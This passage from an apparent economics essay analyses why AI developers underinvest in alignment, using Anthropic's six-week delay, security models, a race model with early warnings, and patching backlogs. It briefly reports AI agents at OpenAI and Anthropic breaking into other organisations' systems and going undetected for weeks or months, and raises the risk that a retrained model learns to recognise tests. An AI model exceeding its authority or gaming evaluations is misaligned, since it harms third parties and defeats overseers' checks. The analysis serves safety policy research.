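One reader of Amodei's essay pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. Both the transfers and the lost time count as alignment investment. If a delay costs a tenth of revenue, as assumed earlier for a one-month delay, six weeks would cost Anthropic about $380 million.

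Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or 5 to 7 percent of its length. This is plausible because Anthropic's rivals can keep training and Anthropic is continuing smaller experiments. But the forecast is about when dangerous capabilities arrive, and Amodei's main stated purpose was to make the next model safer. Six weeks of good alignment work could be worth a lot even if the industry barely slowed down.

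It is also unclear whether the delay was a reaction to the summer's events. Amodei says no incident, or credible concern about one, caused it. If he is right, a developer acted before a failure, which the wait-and-see argument would not predict. The timing suggests July's events had some influence, but Anthropic was also facing lawsuits and had just sold shares to the public. One delay is too little evidence to separate these explanations.

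### When reacting is good enough

A firm that reacts intelligently to attacks may do almost as well as one that plans ahead. Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues (2009) proved this for a simple model in *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security*. The planner knows every weakness in its system but has to divide its budget in advance and cannot change the split. The reactive defender starts knowing nothing, and after each attack it moves some of its budget towards the routes the attacker used. If the attacks continue for long enough, the attacker's total return on its spending is at most slightly higher against the reactive defender than against the best planner.

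The result holds only if the defender survives every attack, sees what the attacker did, and can move its budget freely. AI developers come closest to meeting the last condition because they can quickly assign chips to a different project, though training alignment researchers takes longer.

AI companies often fail to notice incidents when they happen. Transformer cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's agent had been misbehaving for a week before the company noticed, and Anthropic's three incidents went undetected for months. People also might not survive an incident, because they could permanently lose control of a system.

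Barth and colleagues also gave both defenders the same fixed budget. Their proof shows that a firm can learn where to spend its money by reacting to attacks, but it cannot show that the firm will spend enough.

### Warnings that are too costly to act on

Developers could act before a disaster if their tests warned them that one was coming. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, examines whether they would. In its model, two competing labs each have a private warning system. Each lab decides whether to carry out a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

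The labs are afraid of losing their place in the race, so they set too high a threshold of risk for taking action. Even a compelling warning then fails to produce joint action. The paper calls this a hysteresis trap, after hysteresis, the tendency of a system to stay in an old state when conditions have changed.

In a simpler example with invented figures, a safety project costs each lab $50 million and would prevent a disaster that would cost that lab $1 billion. A lab that acts alone also loses $150 million of business to its rival, so it will act alone only if the chance of disaster is above 20 percent. Both labs would gain from acting together at any chance above 5 percent. If their tests put the risk at 12 percent, each waits for the other. If the disaster would cost everyone a total of $5 billion, the project is worthwhile for society at any risk above 1 percent, because the business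 one lab loses goes to the other and is not a loss overall.

Sharing the evidence should help, as it did for the company deciding whether to hire consultants. But a lab gains when an alarming report slows its rival down, so the rival has reason to suspect exaggeration. In the model, a lab that selectively discloses evidence to make a warning look worse can undermine trust in all shared evidence. The warning is most credible when the rival is close to being able to verify it. Altman raised a similar worry in July, saying that any effort to slow down should not look like collusion or an attempt to have regulations written in the labs' favour.

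Anthropic's delay shows that a lab's threshold can be low enough for it to act alone, at least for six weeks. Amodei calls that a very substantial delay, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Microsoft could stop work for two months in 2002 with much less fear of being overtaken, because it already dominated its market. A warning that required a year's delay would be a much harder test for an AI lab. The legislative principles in Amodei's second essay, which Mowshowitz (2026) lists in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, include audits, outside evaluators working within the companies and a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Rules like these would reduce the business a careful lab loses to its rivals.

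### When AI finds flaws faster than people fix them

AI may also narrow the gap by making safety work cheaper, and computer security is an early test of this. In April 2026, Anthropic said that its model Mythos had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Companies could then pay by the hour for work that had required scarce experts.

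Finding a flaw is only the first step in removing it. In *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, published in April, Schneier was less confident that AI could patch flaws as easily as it finds them, because a patch requires a wider understanding of the software. Large organisations also take time to test updates before installing them. Many older devices have no security team to write a patch, and some cannot be patched.

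Suppose it used to cost $10,000 to find a flaw and $5,000 to write, test and distribute the fix. If AI makes finding the flaw a hundred times cheaper, at $100, the total falls from $15,000 to $5,100, which is only about three times cheaper. If a vendor's staff can fix 150 flaws a month and AI starts finding 1,000 a month, the vendor will have a backlog of more than 10,000 within a year.

The backlog is dangerous because attackers have the same tools. Schneier notes that attackers can spread the cost of finding one flaw over many targets. Defenders can share their costs too, but someone has to organise the sharing and pay for fixes that everyone else can use. Society should therefore spend more on repairs when flaws become cheaper to find. If repair budgets stay the same, the security shortfall grows even as the technology improves.

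Alignment has an advantage here. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can replace it for every customer at once, so nobody has to install a patch. Developers lose this advantage when they release a model's weights, because people can go on running old copies for years.

It is harder to tell whether an alignment fix has worked than whether a software patch has. After patching a program, an engineer can repeat the original attack and see whether it fails. A retrained model that passes the original test may have stopped misbehaving, or it may have learned to recognise the test. People are also still a bottleneck, since Anthropic's staff review only a tiny fraction of the records its monitoring system flags. An automated alignment researcher would help most if it could check fixes in a way people had good reason to trust, because only proposing more fixes would recreate the patching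 backlog.

### A cheaper method and a smaller gap

Cheaper alignment work reduces harm, but it doesn't necessarily bring a developer's spending closer to the optimum. The table uses the firm in Gordon and Loeb's model to show why, and assumes that outsiders always lose as much as the firm does. "Protection per dollar" is how much security each dollar buys, and the last column is the additional harm that optimal spending would have prevented.

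| Protection per dollar | Harm at stake | Firm spends | Best for society | Shortfall | Preventable harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | $60,000 | $126,000 | $66,000 (52%) | $94,000 |
| 10 times | Original | $41,000 | $62,000 | $21,000 (34%) | $30,000 |
| 10 times | 10 times | $150,000 | $216,000 | $66,000 (31%) | $94,000 |
| 10 times | 100 times | $496,000 | $706,000 | $210,000 (30%) | $296,000 |

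If protection becomes ten times as productive and nothing else changes, the shortfall drops by about two thirds. If the harm at stake also grows tenfold, the shortfall returns to exactly its original size in dollars. If the harm grows a hundredfold instead, the shortfall is more than three times its original size, even though the firm spends eight times as much and the gap has narrowed in percentage terms.

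Automated research could easily make underfunding alignment more dangerous, because a system that can do alignment research can probably do capability research too. Whether the gap closes depends on which advances faster. Developers have a stronger commercial reason to use the system for capability research, except where alignment also improves the product.

Cheaper methods have their largest effect on firms that were spending nothing. In the same model, the firm with only $150,000 of its own money at stake bought no protection. If protection becomes twice as productive, the first dollar saves the firm $1.92 instead of 96 cents, and it spends about $19,000. AI could similarly lead small developers that can't afford a safety team today to start spending on safety.

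Cheaper safety work may not shorten release delays much. If an alignment check requires a developer to watch a model for a month before release, the check will still take a month however little the researchers cost. A developer racing competitors might have an enormous amount of nearly free safety research and still not wait long enough to use it.

### Following the money after an incident

The best evidence on the effect of incidents would be several years of data on safety spending at the same companies, before and after July 2026. Researchers could compare OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents broke into other organisations' systems, with developers that had no known incident, counting staff, computing power and delays. A rise in safety spending would count against a chronic shortfall if it lasted through the next two or three generations of models, but would support the forecast of one if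 it disappeared when a rival caught up.

Anthropic's delay offers a quicker test. If the company published the standard it wants to reach, outsiders could see in January whether it starts training because it has met the standard or because the six weeks are over. Other developers could publish in advance which test results would make them delay a model and for how long. If they got those results and kept training, the warning model would look more realistic.

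Tracking the backlog of known but unfixed alignment problems would show whether cheaper safety work is closing the gap. Developers could report how many such problems they have, how long each has gone unfixed, and what a verified repair would cost. Auditors could then estimate how many of those repairs would cost less than the harm they prevent, counting harm to everyone. If that number falls as AI takes over more of the research, the gap is closing. If it grows even as each repair gets cheaper, developers are still underinvesting.
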